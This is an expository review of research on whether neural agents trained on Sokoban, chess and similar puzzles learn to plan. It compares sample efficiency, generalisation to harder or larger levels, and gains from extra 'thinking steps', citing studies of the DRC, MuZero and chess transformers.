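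Systems that have the rules still learn such things. *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a Sokoban solver that computes the possible pushes but trains a neural network to guide its tree search. Thinker, the agent of Chung and colleagues, learns both a model and how to use it. Before each real move it makes 19 imaginary ones, and it can return to the current board at any point. It also learns a rough policy and a rough estimate of how good each board is. When the team removed both of these, together with some running statistics about the imagined futures, the agent failed to learn to plan, even though it had a memory. A planner therefore has to learn much of what a reactive policy learns, and having the rules saves it less data than the argument implies.

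The full version of Thinker solved 88% of levels after 20 million steps, slightly more than the published DRC. After 50 million steps it solved 94.5%, while the same learning algorithm without the model solved 56.7%. This is good evidence that planning can speed up learning in Sokoban, but weaker evidence that a fast learner must be planning, since the DRC learned almost as fast as Thinker without an explicit model and MuZero learned much more slowly despite having one.

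### Training on few levels

To see how much variety their agent needed, Guez and colleagues trained it on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 unfiltered levels. They drew the smaller sets from the full one and cycled through them repeatedly during training. They trained both DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on each set and tested every network on the same unseen levels.

Guez and colleagues measured memorisation by the generalisation gap, the share of training levels solved minus the share of test levels solved. With 10,000 training levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). DRC(3,3), the larger network, also solved more of the unseen levels at every training set size. This is surprising in classical statistics, where a model with more parameters usually has more room to memorise. They found much the same in Boxworld, with sets of about 22,000, 5,000 and 800 levels. In this puzzle,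 the player opens coloured boxes with matching keys and can get stuck by opening the wrong one.

The small gap is strong evidence that DRC(3,3) did not store separate answers for its training levels, although it had ample opportunity to. But the gap doesn't distinguish planning from general rules of thumb, because those also carry over to unseen levels. A network with more layers and ticks can apply more complicated rules.

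Networks trained on only 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels. In supervised learning, where a network learns from examples labelled with the correct answers, a smaller set is normally easier to fit. But a reinforcement learner gets no answers, so it has to find a solution by chance before it can learn from it, and at first it will do so mainly on the easiest levels. Guez and colleagues think that a large collection works as a natural curriculum, in which skills from the easy levels make slightly harder ones solvable, and so on. A small collection has fewer easy levels and bigger jumps in difficulty, so the agent may never solve some of its levels.

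This explanation is plausible, though they didn't test it directly. Other researchers build such a curriculum on purpose. *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (2021) describes a system that breaks a hard puzzle into a pool of sub-puzzles and adjusts which ones it practises based on how well the learner is doing.

The result also bears on the claim that a planner needs only the rules. A thousand levels, each replayed many times, show every rule of Sokoban repeatedly. If the DRC needed only the rules, it should have learned almost as well from 1,000 levels as from 900,000. It evidently needed something else, such as experience of which moves lead to success. Someone who thinks the DRC plans can reply that it must first learn, by trial and error, how to plan, and that this requires varied levels. That may well be right, but it is inconsistent with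 the idea that a planner needs little data because rules are simple.

### Networks that suit the puzzle

The DRC's square-by-square design might be enough to explain its fast learning without any planning, because the network doesn't have to learn that Sokoban is played on a grid. The flat LSTM lacked this design and solved only 5% of levels after 20 million steps, despite having memory and three ticks per move. However, it also had to compress the encoded board from 3,200 numbers to 200 before its memory could use them, and this alone might have slowed its learning.

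Gridworld gives a clearer case. In this task, the agent walks to a goal on a 32-by-32 grid and must avoid obstacles. The value iteration network, or VIN, which *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) introduced, suits it almost perfectly. Value iteration is a classical planning algorithm that works out how good each state is from the states next to it, repeating

V(s) ← max_a [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

until the values settle. *R(s, a)* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *s′* is the state it leads to. A VIN performs an approximate version with convolutions, keeping a value for each square and learning the rewards and transitions from data.

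Guez and colleagues found that the VIN solved 80% of Gridworld levels after a million steps, against 30% for DRC(3,3) and 3% for a CNN. After ten million steps, the DRC solved 99% and the VIN 97%. On Sokoban, the VIN reached only 56% after a billion steps. A likely explanation is that in Gridworld only the player's square changes, so one value per square is enough, whereas in Sokoban the value of standing on a square depends on where all the boxes are and changes with every push. Careless tuning is a less likely explanation, because the team tried 102 combinations of settings and averaged the five best runs.

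How well a network fits its task seems to matter more than whether it contains a planner. The VIN's early lead on Gridworld could, taken alone, be credited to planning, but the same planning module learned slowly on Sokoban. One could reasonably object that a VIN can't represent Sokoban properly and so isn't a fair example of a planner there, but that would still mean that fit matters.

Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018), in *Gated Path Planning Networks*, asked whether the VIN's planning structure was necessary. They replaced its update with that of an LSTM, which made it a relative of the DRC, and adjusted the widths so that both networks had about the same number of parameters. They trained both to find shortest paths through 15-by-15 mazes. With 25,000 mazes that allowed moves in four directions, the VIN chose a shortest path from 93.9% of starting squares, against 99.2% for the LSTM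 version. With 10,000 mazes, the gap widened to 90.3% against 97.8%, although Lee and colleagues had thought the VIN's built-in planning might help most when data was scarce. They suggest that the VIN may simply be hard to train. Whatever the reason, the network that did better on little data was a convolutional LSTM with no built-in planning algorithm, and it learned without any reward. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise attribute their recurrent network's faster learning, compared with a ResNet, to its inductive biases.

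As a related check, Guez and colleagues trained their two DRCs by supervised imitation, in which a network learns to predict an expert player's moves and doesn't have to find solutions itself. On small datasets, both made similar numbers of errors in training, but DRC(3,3) again did better on unseen levels. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the architecture, since it doesn't depend on luckier exploration or on anything specific to learning from reward. The network might predict the expert's moves by working out plans of its own, but it might equally have learned better rules of thumb.

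### Learning quickly and looking ahead

Another gap in the argument is that it concerns how an agent learns, while the question is how it decides. An agent that uses background planning can learn from few real steps and still act purely by habit, without planning at decision time. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that planning in MuZero helps mostly during learning. Every change to the DRC's weights comes from real play, not imagined experience. If the DRC plans when it moves, this could speed up its learning only indirectly, by giving it better games to learn from or by letting a procedure it learned on one level work on others.

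van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, argue that the speed of learning a single task is a poor measure of model-based behaviour because it also reflects exploration, generalisation and how the agent represents its situation. They showed this on a small grid with an exit at each end. They measured regret, the number of training steps weighted by the share of test runs the agent failed, so lower is better. Sarsa(λ), a simple model-free method, had a regret of about 30,000. An agent that learned a model and planned with it had about 7,000, as the argument would predict. But when they added an irrelevant variable that multiplied the number of states by five, the planner's regret rose to 33,000, and when they cut its learning rate to a tenth, it rose to 79,000. Judged by learning speed, both versions would look less like planners than Sarsa(λ) does.

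Their alternative test measures how an agent responds to a local change. At first, one exit gives a reward of 4 and the other 2, so the agent learns to head for the first from most of the grid. The experimenters then cut the first exit's reward to 1 and let the agent discover this only from starting points beyond a one-way passage beside that exit. When they put the agent back in the middle of the grid, all three versions of the planner immediately went to the other exit and had zero further regret, while Sarsa(λ) had about 15,000. On a version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, MuZero's planning was obvious in how it adapted but barely visible in how fast it learned. Learning from scratch, its fastest-learning version had a regret of 12,200, against 12,600 for Sarsa(λ). After a local change, the figures were 2,500 and 7,300.

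### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test of whether planning makes the DRC learn quickly would compare it with a network that had the same input, parameter count, grid of memories and layers of computation per move. Both would train on the same levels and receive equal tuning. Ideally they would also learn from the same recorded games, as in the imitation experiment, because otherwise the better agent soon collects better data.

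Computation needs particular care, because a planner can use more of it to learn from less data. In *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, Moerland, Deichler and colleagues (2020) gave a planning agent a perfect model and a fixed total running time, and varied how many imagined futures it explored before each move. In a car-driving task, it completed 750 episodes when it explored 16 futures per move, 332 with 32, and 93 with 128. The agent with 128 futures needed the fewest episodes to reach a given stage of learning, but it used more computation, and the agent with 32 performed best in the end. Comparing them by episodes alone would have made the agent with 128 futures look better than it was.

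Guez and colleagues came closest to matching computation by comparing DRC(3,3) with DRC(9,1), nine layers run once, and DRC(1,9), one layer run nine times. All three perform nine layers of computation per move. DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended up about as good on unfiltered levels. When trained on medium levels instead, it finished ahead, with 94% against 91.5% after a billion steps. DRC(1,9) was less effective. The simplest explanation for DRC(9,1)'s slow start is that it had about three times as many recurrent weights to adjust. None of these networks is a version of the DRC that can't plan, and such a version is hard to define because the DRC has no planning component to remove.

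## Coping with new and harder problems

Guez and colleagues expected a planner to generalise well. They argued that a simple learned function will struggle to predict accurately across a huge range of situations, such as the value of every chess position, whereas a planner can search from the current position to work out the predictions it needs. On this argument, search keeps working outside training, where stored responses fail, because the rules it relies on haven't changed.

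Researchers have tested Sokoban agents on four kinds of unfamiliar problem. New levels from the same generator differ from the training levels only in layout. Levels with more boxes also give the agent more to do. Harder levels come from the same generator but were selected because an earlier network repeatedly failed to solve them. On larger boards, information has to travel farther across the network's grid.

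### New layouts and extra boxes

New layouts are the easiest test. Even the plain convolutional network, which has no memory, solved 92% of unfiltered test levels. As with the small training sets, success on new layouts shows that an agent hasn't memorised the solutions, but it may still be using general rules of thumb.

Guez and colleagues also tested networks trained on four boxes on levels with up to seven, using a board of the same size. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5%, and it still solved more than 90% of levels. DRC(1,1)'s performance fell by 18.5%, and it solved fewer than 80%. The performance of I2A, an agent from 2017, had fallen by 34% in the same setup.

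The result for I2A fits the argument poorly, because its performance fell the most even though it is the only one of the three that uses an explicit model to look ahead. Its model may have been less accurate on crowded boards.

With extra boxes, DRC(3,3) lost much less performance than DRC(1,1), although each network applies the same local filters at every square. That design therefore can't be the whole explanation, and DRC(3,3)'s extra computation or its roughly 300,000 extra parameters must have helped. But an extra box creates few new local situations. A rule about corners applies however many boxes there are, and once three of the seven boxes are on their targets, the agent has four left to place, as in training. Both a planner and a network with many good rules and enough computation to apply them should therefore lose little performance.

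### Levels selected as harder

*Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024), the first version of the study by Taufeeque and colleagues, compared the DRC and the ResNet on harder levels. After both had trained on unfiltered levels for two billion steps, the DRC solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels and 42.8% of hard ones, while the ResNet solved 97.9% and 26.2%.

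Measured by the ratio of their failures, the DRC's advantage over the ResNet was smaller on hard levels than on unfiltered ones. The DRC failed a third as many unfiltered levels as the ResNet (7 in a thousand against 21), but more than three quarters as many hard ones. Its lead in percentage points grew from 1.4 on unfiltered levels to 16.6 on hard ones, but the first gap had to be small because both networks solved nearly all the unfiltered levels.

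A less noticed result in the same study avoids this problem. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues took checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training, and plotted each one's success on unfiltered levels against its success on medium and hard levels. The recurrent DRC and the ResNet followed the same curve, with the DRC further along it. When checkpoints were equally good at unfiltered levels, the DRC was no better than the ResNet at harder ones, which the team found counterintuitive.

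Their published figures include two exact matches:

| Unfiltered levels solved by both | DRC(3,3) on medium levels | ResNet on medium levels |
|---|---|---|
| 95.4% | 47.9%, after 100 million steps | 50.0%, after 1 billion steps |
| 97.9% | 66.6%, after 500 million steps | 59.4%, after 2 billion steps |

The ResNet is slightly ahead in the first pair and the DRC is clearly ahead in the second. The second result may suggest that the DRC has a real advantage once both networks are very good. But the whole curve is better evidence than either pair, because the figures come from one training run of each network and luck on a few levels could change which checkpoints count as equal. At 97.9%, each network had failed only 21 of the 1,000 unfiltered test levels.

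If the DRC planned and the ResNet only applied stored responses, then by this argument the DRC should do better on harder levels even when the two were equally good at ordinary ones. Mostly it didn't. This could mean that neither network plans or that both do, since 27 layers leave room for a step-by-step procedure. The comparison also suggests that the DRC's higher final score on hard levels comes largely from its faster learning, since the ResNet needed four to ten times as many training steps to reach the same performance. In that case, learning from little data and coping with harder levels are not independent evidence of planning.

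Both harder sets consist of levels that some DRC failed, which puts similar networks at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good networks each fail 100 levels out of 10,000, but not the same 100. On a test set made from the first network's failures, the first network would fail every level and the second would solve most of them. The medium and hard sets may likewise contain disproportionately many levels that are difficult for DRCs in particular, which could have hidden a real advantage of the DRC over the ResNet in the matched comparison.

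Selecting problems that an agent fails to solve can also favour one type of problem. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used chess puzzles that a strong network solved and a weaker version did not, in order to exclude those that could be solved by rules of thumb. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, compared with 47% in the original collection, usually because the opponent was taking a piece that the player had sacrificed. The filter had favoured sacrifices, which are only one kind of difficult chess. The harder Sokoban sets may favour particular layouts in the same way.

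How difficult a level is for an agent also depends on the levels it trained on. When Guez and colleagues trained DRC(9,1) on medium levels, it solved 80% of the hard ones, nearly twice the share solved by the later study's DRC, which was trained on unfiltered levels. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in design, but much of the hard levels' difficulty probably came from the lack of similar levels in training.

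Guez and colleagues also ran an explicit tree search that used a small DRC(1,1) to suggest moves, and it solved 94% of the hard levels. This fits the argument, but the search took ten hours, while DRC(9,1) took less than 48 minutes.

### Larger boards

Convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the DRC's output head flattens a ten-by-ten grid into a list of fixed length. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the head and tested the network on public collections of Sokoban levels. It solved 59 (about 12%) of the 480 levels that were larger than ten squares in both dimensions.

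The success rate varied widely between collections. Three of them, Simple Sokoban and the two called Sokoban Jr., account for 56 of the 59 solved levels. The network solved only three of the 370 levels in the other collections. Within those three collections, it solved 51% of the larger levels and 78% of the rest, so size made a difference. But it failed all 40 levels of a collection called Nabokosmos, none of which is larger than ten squares in both dimensions. It generally did best on the collections that people find easiest.

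These results show that what the DRC learned isn't tied to a ten-by-ten board, since a policy that depended on the board's exact dimensions would have solved almost nothing. They are weaker evidence about planning, because the network applies the same filters everywhere, so a rule it learned for one part of a small board will work in any part of a large one. A search program given enough time would have solved many of the levels that the DRC failed. On this test the DRC falls between that policy and the search program, and it looks like either a planner that can't look far ahead or a large set of rules that doesn't cover every situation.

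### More computation and longer tasks

DRC(3,3) coped with extra boxes better than DRC(1,1), possibly because it computes more before each move. Ghugare and colleagues studied the effect of computation directly, first in theory and then in experiments.

For the theory, they treated a policy as a computer program that reads a description of the current state, *n* bits long, and then outputs one of two actions. A policy is *t*-bounded if it always finishes within *t(n)* steps, and Π_t is the set of all such policies. They also capped the length of the programs, since any real policy has to fit in a finite memory. Their first theorem concerns two time limits, *g* and *t*, with

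g(n) = o(t(n) / log t(n)),

which means that *g(n)* becomes negligible beside t(n)/log t(n) as *n* grows. For example, g(n) = n² and t(n) = n³ meet this condition. For any such pair, there is a task whose best policy needs only about *t(n)* steps per action, and on which every policy in Π_g does arbitrarily worse. The proof adapts the time hierarchy theorem, a classic result that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time.

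The second theorem is about generalisation. Under the same condition, there is a task with many possible goals on which the best *g*-bounded policy does as well as the best policy overall for every goal in training, but does arbitrarily worse on infinitely many test goals that take more moves to reach. A policy with too little computation can therefore score perfectly in training by using a shortcut that fails on more distant goals, where only a policy that computes for longer can run the procedure that still works.

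Both theorems prove only that such tasks exist. They don't show that Sokoban is one of them, or that learning from reward would find the better policy. They also concern only how many steps a policy takes, not what it does in them. The policy might use the extra steps to compare plans or, just as well, to do a long piece of arithmetic.

For the experiments, Ghugare and colleagues built a small recurrent policy around what they call an interpolation recurrent unit, or IRU. It starts with a list of zeros, *c*, and repeatedly updates it:

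c_{i+1} = f_i × c_i + (1 − f_i) × I_i

The gate *f_i* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old value to keep. *I_i* is new content. The network computes both from the observation and the current *c*, and a shortcut connection adds the old *c* to the result. IRU-(10) performs ten updates with the same weights, so it computes more than IRU-(1) without more parameters. Unlike the DRC, it starts from zeros at each move, so it can't carry a partly finished plan to the next move.

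Their Boxpick tasks resemble Sokoban, except that the agent picks boxes up and carries them. In some versions, the agent trained on boards with only one or two boxes out of place and was tested on boards with all of them out of place. In others, it trained on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board and was tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. They also used Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch flips the ones around it and the aim is to produce a given pattern. The test patterns took more presses than the training ones.

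The IRU did better than a plain feed-forward network on all of these longer tasks. It also beat a ResNet with about five times as many parameters on four tasks out of five or six (the paper gives both totals). But the IRU had often learned the training tasks better too. On four-by-five Lights Out, it reached 72% in training, while the ResNet stayed below 1%. The IRU's advantage might have been smaller in a comparison between networks with equal training scores, like the one between the Sokoban checkpoints. Repetition alone wasn't enough, because repeating a ResNet block in the same way didn't bring the same benefit.

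An agent that computes more might do better because it collects better experience or because it learns more from the same experience. To separate the two, Ghugare and colleagues trained a second, passive agent on two Boxpick tasks, using only the data that an active agent had collected. The passive agent improved most when it used five updates per move, even if the active agent used only one. This active agent played badly, but its games contained almost everything needed to learn good play. When the active agent used five updates and the passive agent used one, the passive agent did worse than a one-update agent that collected its own data. More computation for the active agent slightly improved the passive agent's results on training tasks and slightly lowered them on the longer tests.

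This strengthens the case that computation itself helps a policy generalise, and that better exploration isn't the main reason. Ghugare and colleagues also estimated how much an agent would lose by switching from five updates to one for the next *n* moves. The loss grew with *n*, peaked in the first half of an episode and fell towards zero once most boxes were in place. They attribute this to early choices being both difficult and crucial. A planner should show this pattern, but so should any complicated procedure that matters most when there is a lot left to do.

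In Lights Out, an agent could use extra computation to generalise without planning. Pressing a switch twice has no effect, and the order of the presses doesn't matter, so a solution is just a set of switches to press once. An agent can find this set by solving a system of equations in which every number is 0 or 1. The standard method, Gaussian elimination, works through the equations one unknown at a time. A policy that used it would need more steps for larger grids and would work however many presses a pattern required, but it would never compare courses of action or predict what a press would do to the grid. Nobody knows whether the IRU learned such a method, but its success on longer Lights Out puzzles gives no reason to prefer planning as the explanation.

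### Planners that generalise poorly

The argument also claims that search keeps working outside training. Hamrick and colleagues tested this with MuZero on Minipacman, a small version of Pac-Man. They trained it on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested it on new ones, some similar to the training mazes and some of a different type. Before each move, MuZero runs simulations, each adding one step to its tree of imagined futures. With its learned model, running up to 125 simulations per move improved performance in the new mazes only very slightly. With more simulations, performance dropped sharply as errors in the model built up over longer imagined sequences.

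They then gave MuZero the game's own simulator in place of the learned model. Search now helped somewhat more, particularly for agents that had trained on few mazes. But performance levelled off far below that of an agent trained directly on the new mazes, and it began to fall at 3,125 simulations. The simulator predicted the game perfectly, so the remaining problem lay in MuZero's learned policy and value estimates. The search uses the policy to help choose which moves to explore, and the value estimates to evaluate the positions where it stops.

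In Sokoban, Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search with breadth-first search, which examines every possible move at one depth before going deeper. Even with a perfect simulator, the agent did much worse than when it followed its learned policy without searching. They attribute this to unreliable value estimates for positions that the policy rarely reaches. Breadth-first search visits many of those positions and sometimes chooses one because of an error in its estimated value.

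A program such as A* continues until it finds a solved board, so it never has to rely on a learned estimate of an unsolved one. A planner with little time has to stop early and estimate the value of the position it has reached. That estimate is a stored response, and like any other it can fail in unfamiliar positions. The claim that search carries over to new and harder problems is therefore much stronger for a program that can run for fifteen minutes than for a network with nine layers of computation per move. Hamrick and colleagues add that if an agent's policy and value estimates do generalise, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model to generalise.

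A planner may fail on harder levels because its value estimates don't carry over to them, so failure isn't good evidence against planning. Success is also weaker evidence for planning, because it may be due more to the learned estimates than to the planning.

### Chess networks that do not search

Chess provides the reverse case. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess engine that works by search. The network has 270 million parameters and was trained on about 15 billion evaluations of possible moves from 10 million games. It plays by scoring each legal move and picking the best, without working through any replies.

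In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that searches, solved 95.6% with 400 simulations per move. Stockfish had done the searching for the network beforehand, in evaluations that would have taken one processor nearly 8,900 days. The network is one of the clearest examples of an amortised policy, and it copes very well with positions it has never seen.

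New kinds of position are a harder test. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size to copy Stockfish's chosen moves, but removed from its data all positions that can arise only when a pawn is promoted to another piece, such as boards with three white queens. On puzzles with such positions, 99.6% of its moves were still legal, and it fully solved 54.7% of the puzzles, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. They also tested it on invented, extreme boards with as many as fifteen knights, where 90% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. Its knowledge of how the pieces move carried over to unfamiliar positions much better than its ability to choose the best move.

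Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of the six in ordinary chess, fifth in Chess960, where the pieces on the back row start in a random order, and last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king. Against opponents on Lichess, however, its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in ordinary chess (1550). They suggest that Chess960 is harder for people too, because they also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in both games.

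The Chess960 tournament is some of the best evidence for the original argument, because the unfamiliar starting positions hurt the stored responses more than they hurt the search. But a search program copes with new problems only as long as its rules and its goal still apply. In Horde, White has no king, so ordinary Stockfish, which is built to checkmate one, couldn't play, and the team had to use a version designed for chess variants. The transformer could still play, and it won 76 of its 250 games as Black.

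How well these networks play also depends on their design. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, gave a transformer a better way to represent the squares' relative positions, and it matched the earlier grandmaster-level transformers with a thirtieth of the computation. As with the DRC, a design that suits the board can make a network much stronger whether or not it plans.

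A network that runs no search program might still look ahead internally. Jenner and colleagues found signs of this in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with tree search. They studied only the network that proposes moves, which makes a single pass through its 15 layers for each position. Without search, it plays about as well as the network of Ruoss and colleagues.

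"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles to test whether the network represents the player's second move before choosing the first. The researchers replaced the network's activity at one square with its activity from a slightly altered position, then measured how much less it favoured the correct first move. In the tenth layer, doing this at the square where the second move would end had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move ends, even the most influential of the other squares had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to 37%. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple probe could also read the player's second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

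In the terms used here, this is evidence of a plan, because the network represents a future move and that representation affects what it does now. The tests don't show the network comparing several plans, so they aren't evidence of search. The puzzles were also selected because this network solved them and a weaker one didn't. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Leela's network probably looks ahead in some positions and relies on habit in others.

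This makes chess a less clear counterexample than it first appears. The network of Ruoss and colleagues runs no search, but its play alone can't rule out that it looks ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a follow-up on Leela, found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though the effect weakens for more distant moves. Even with access to the network's internal activity, the study could not determine whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

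## Doing better with more computation

The third sign of planning that Guez and colleagues proposed is that an agent should do better with more time to compute. This is easier to test than the other two signs because the same network, with the same weights, can play the same levels with and without extra time. Researchers don't need a second network that differs from the first only in its ability to plan.

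### The thinking-time test

The experimenter freezes the weights of a trained network and starts a level. The network receives the first board and runs its usual N ticks, but the experimenter ignores the action it chooses and presents the same board again. The network's memory still changes with every tick. After *n* of these thinking steps, the agent plays the level normally. The experimenter also runs the same levels without thinking steps and compares the results.

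If S(n) is the share of levels the agent solves after *n* thinking steps, the thinking-time gain is

Δ(n) = S(n) − S(0).

Extra time can also make an agent fail a level it would otherwise have solved, so the gain equals the share of newly solved levels minus the share of newly failed ones. The gain can therefore be small even when extra time changes the outcome on many levels.

A DRC(D,N) network normally computes D × N layers before its first move. With *n* thinking steps added, it computes D × N × (n + 1) layers before that move. For DRC(3,3), six thinking steps raise the total from 9 layers to 63.

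Guez and colleagues made their agent wait by using a no-op, an action that has no effect on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues' main agent has no such action, so they repeatedly fed it the first board without carrying out its moves. These thinking steps take place outside the game and carry no penalty.

Guez and colleagues compared making their agent wait to giving a search program more time. With more time, a search program can examine more continuations and is more likely to find one that solves the level. They expected the extra time to help most where wrong decisions are irreversible, as they often are in Sokoban. An agent that only looks up a stored response to the board should gain nothing from waiting, because the board doesn't change. Their agent did better after waiting, and they concluded that it had "one of the essential properties of a planning algorithm".

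The weak point in this argument is that other procedures besides search also improve with time. For example, you can approximate the square root of 2 by starting with a guess *x* and repeatedly replacing it with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, very close to the true value of 1.41421. Each round improves the answer, but the procedure never compares alternatives or predicts the consequences of an action. A multi-step heuristic in Sokoban could improve in the same way. A gain from extra time is good evidence that a network hasn't finished its useful computation when it would normally make its first move, but it doesn't show what kind of computation remains.

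### Gains and losses

Guez and colleagues tested five trained networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, with up to ten thinking steps. The DRCs solved about 5% more levels with the extra steps. A fully connected LSTM, which had a memory but no grid, did not improve.

The LSTM is a more useful comparison than the ResNet because its memory could have let it benefit from extra time. It didn't benefit, so recurrence alone doesn't guarantee a gain. Having only one layer and one tick can't fully explain this, because Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain in DRC(1,1), which also has one of each. The LSTM's lack of a grid may matter more. It was also probably a weak player, since even the larger flat LSTM described earlier solved only 74% of unfiltered levels after a billion training steps. It may have failed to gain because it hadn't learned to plan or because it hadn't learned much about Sokoban.

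Bush and colleagues also found that their DRC(3,3) solved more medium and hard levels when given up to five thinking steps. They then tested two other shapes of network, each trained for 100 million steps. On medium levels, five thinking steps gave DRC(9,1) a gain of 5.3% and DRC(1,9) a gain of only 0.8%, although both received the same 45 extra layers of computation. The amount of extra computation therefore doesn't determine the gain. DRC(1,9) is the network built around repetition, so its smaller gain is surprising, though it has far fewer parameters and was the weaker player to begin with. If it was tested on 1,000 levels, as the main agent was, 0.8% would be a net gain of eight levels, which could easily be chance.

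The most detailed results come from the replication. In its first version, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues reported that the DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of medium levels without thinking steps and 81.3% with six, the best result for any number of steps they tried. They also compared the two conditions level by level:

| Six thinking steps compared with none | Share of medium levels |
|---|---|
| Newly solved | 6.87% |
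| Newly failed | 2.23% |
| Solved both times, with a better return | 18.98% |
| Solved both times, with a worse return | 5.26% |
| Solved both times, with the same return | about 50.1% |
| Failed both times | about 16.5% |

The last two rows follow from the others by subtraction. The net gain is 6.87 − 2.23 = 4.64 percentage points, about a fifth of the 23.4% of levels that the agent failed without extra time. For every three levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, there was about one that it solved only without them. Extra time changed the outcome or the return on about a third of levels, a much larger share than the net gain.

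Taufeeque and colleagues describe three medium levels that illustrate these changes. In one, the agent without thinking steps moves one box too early, then blocks a second while trying to put a third onto its target. With six thinking steps, it puts the third box on its target first, which leaves room for the second. In another, the agent solves the puzzle either way, but it walks back and forth several times before pushing anything unless it has thinking steps, in which case it goes straight to the first box. In the last, thinking steps make its solution slower, because it places the boxes in a worse order and has to double back.

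On a solved level, a higher return mostly means fewer steps, since the rewards for the boxes and for finishing are the same. The second example suggests that the agent saved many of those steps because, with enough time to compute before its first move, it no longer had to wander.

### What the early peak implies

Accounts differ slightly on what happens after six steps. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the first results, describes a plateau or slight decline from that point. The 2025 revision of the full paper reports a 4.7% gain at six steps and a slight drop beyond sixteen. The curve thus rises quickly, stays nearly flat for a while and then falls a little.

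Given enough time and memory, A* solves any solvable level, so its success rate keeps rising until it reaches 100%. In contrast, the DRC still failed almost 19% of medium levels after six thinking steps, and waiting longer didn't help. It also lost 2.23% of levels by having more time, which wouldn't happen to a search that judges plans accurately and keeps the best one it has found.

These results make an open-ended search unlikely but are compatible with more limited kinds of planning. The repairer, the hypothetical agent that revises a single plan, would stop improving once it could find no more faults, even if it had overlooked some. A search with unreliable estimates might replace a good plan with a worse one. MuZero, which does search, also performed worse in Minipacman when it ran too many simulations. The DRC's training may also impose a limit, because it rewards the network for solving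 levels quickly and gives it little practice at processing the same board dozens of times in a row. But the square-root procedure levels off too, so the plateau doesn't favour planning over a multi-step heuristic.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried much longer waits on the public Sokoban collections, repeatedly doubling the number of thinking steps from 2 up to 128. Most collections stopped benefiting after two to four steps. On the 480 larger boards, choosing the best number of steps for each collection raised the number of levels solved from 59 to only 67. Even this overstates the benefit, because the best of several attempts can't be worse than the first.

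Results on a few levels differed from the average. The network solved one level with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more. It solved another only with 32 or more, and a third only with 128. It may have solved the third by chance, since this was one level among more than a thousand and the network had many chances to find a solution. These levels show that the best number of thinking steps varies, but they don't show that the network can search for as long as a hard level requires.

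The same study tested the network on zigzag levels, where the agent takes boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. These levels are long but straightforward, and the network solved them on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares. It failed on every larger board, however many thinking steps it had. A search program would need only more time to follow the longer path, so something other than thinking time evidently limited the network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later strengthened some of the same network's connections by a factor of 1.4 and got it to solve a 40-by-40 level, which suggests that it had trouble sustaining long paths.

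### Which levels benefit

If extra time helps the agent look further ahead, it should help most on levels with long solutions or early traps. Taufeeque and colleagues grouped levels by how many thinking steps DRC(3,3) needed to solve them, and used A* to find each level's shortest solution. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. Extra steps also helped DRC(1,1) solve more levels, but those levels did not tend to have longer solutions.

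The number of thinking steps had hardly any relation to the number of positions that A* had to expand, meaning those from which it tried every possible move. The number of expansions depends on more than the length of the solution. A* can find a long solution with few expansions if each push brings a box closer to a target, because its distance estimate then favours the right moves, but it can need far more to find a shorter solution in which a box first has to move away from every target. If the DRC searched as A* does, levels that required more expansions should also have required more thinking steps.

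Taufeeque and colleagues cite this result as one reason to think that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the best, although they have low confidence in that conclusion. Their caution is justified, because different levels would be hard for a search that used a better estimate or worked backwards from the targets. The result is good evidence that the network doesn't run this particular A* program internally, but weak evidence that it doesn't search at all.

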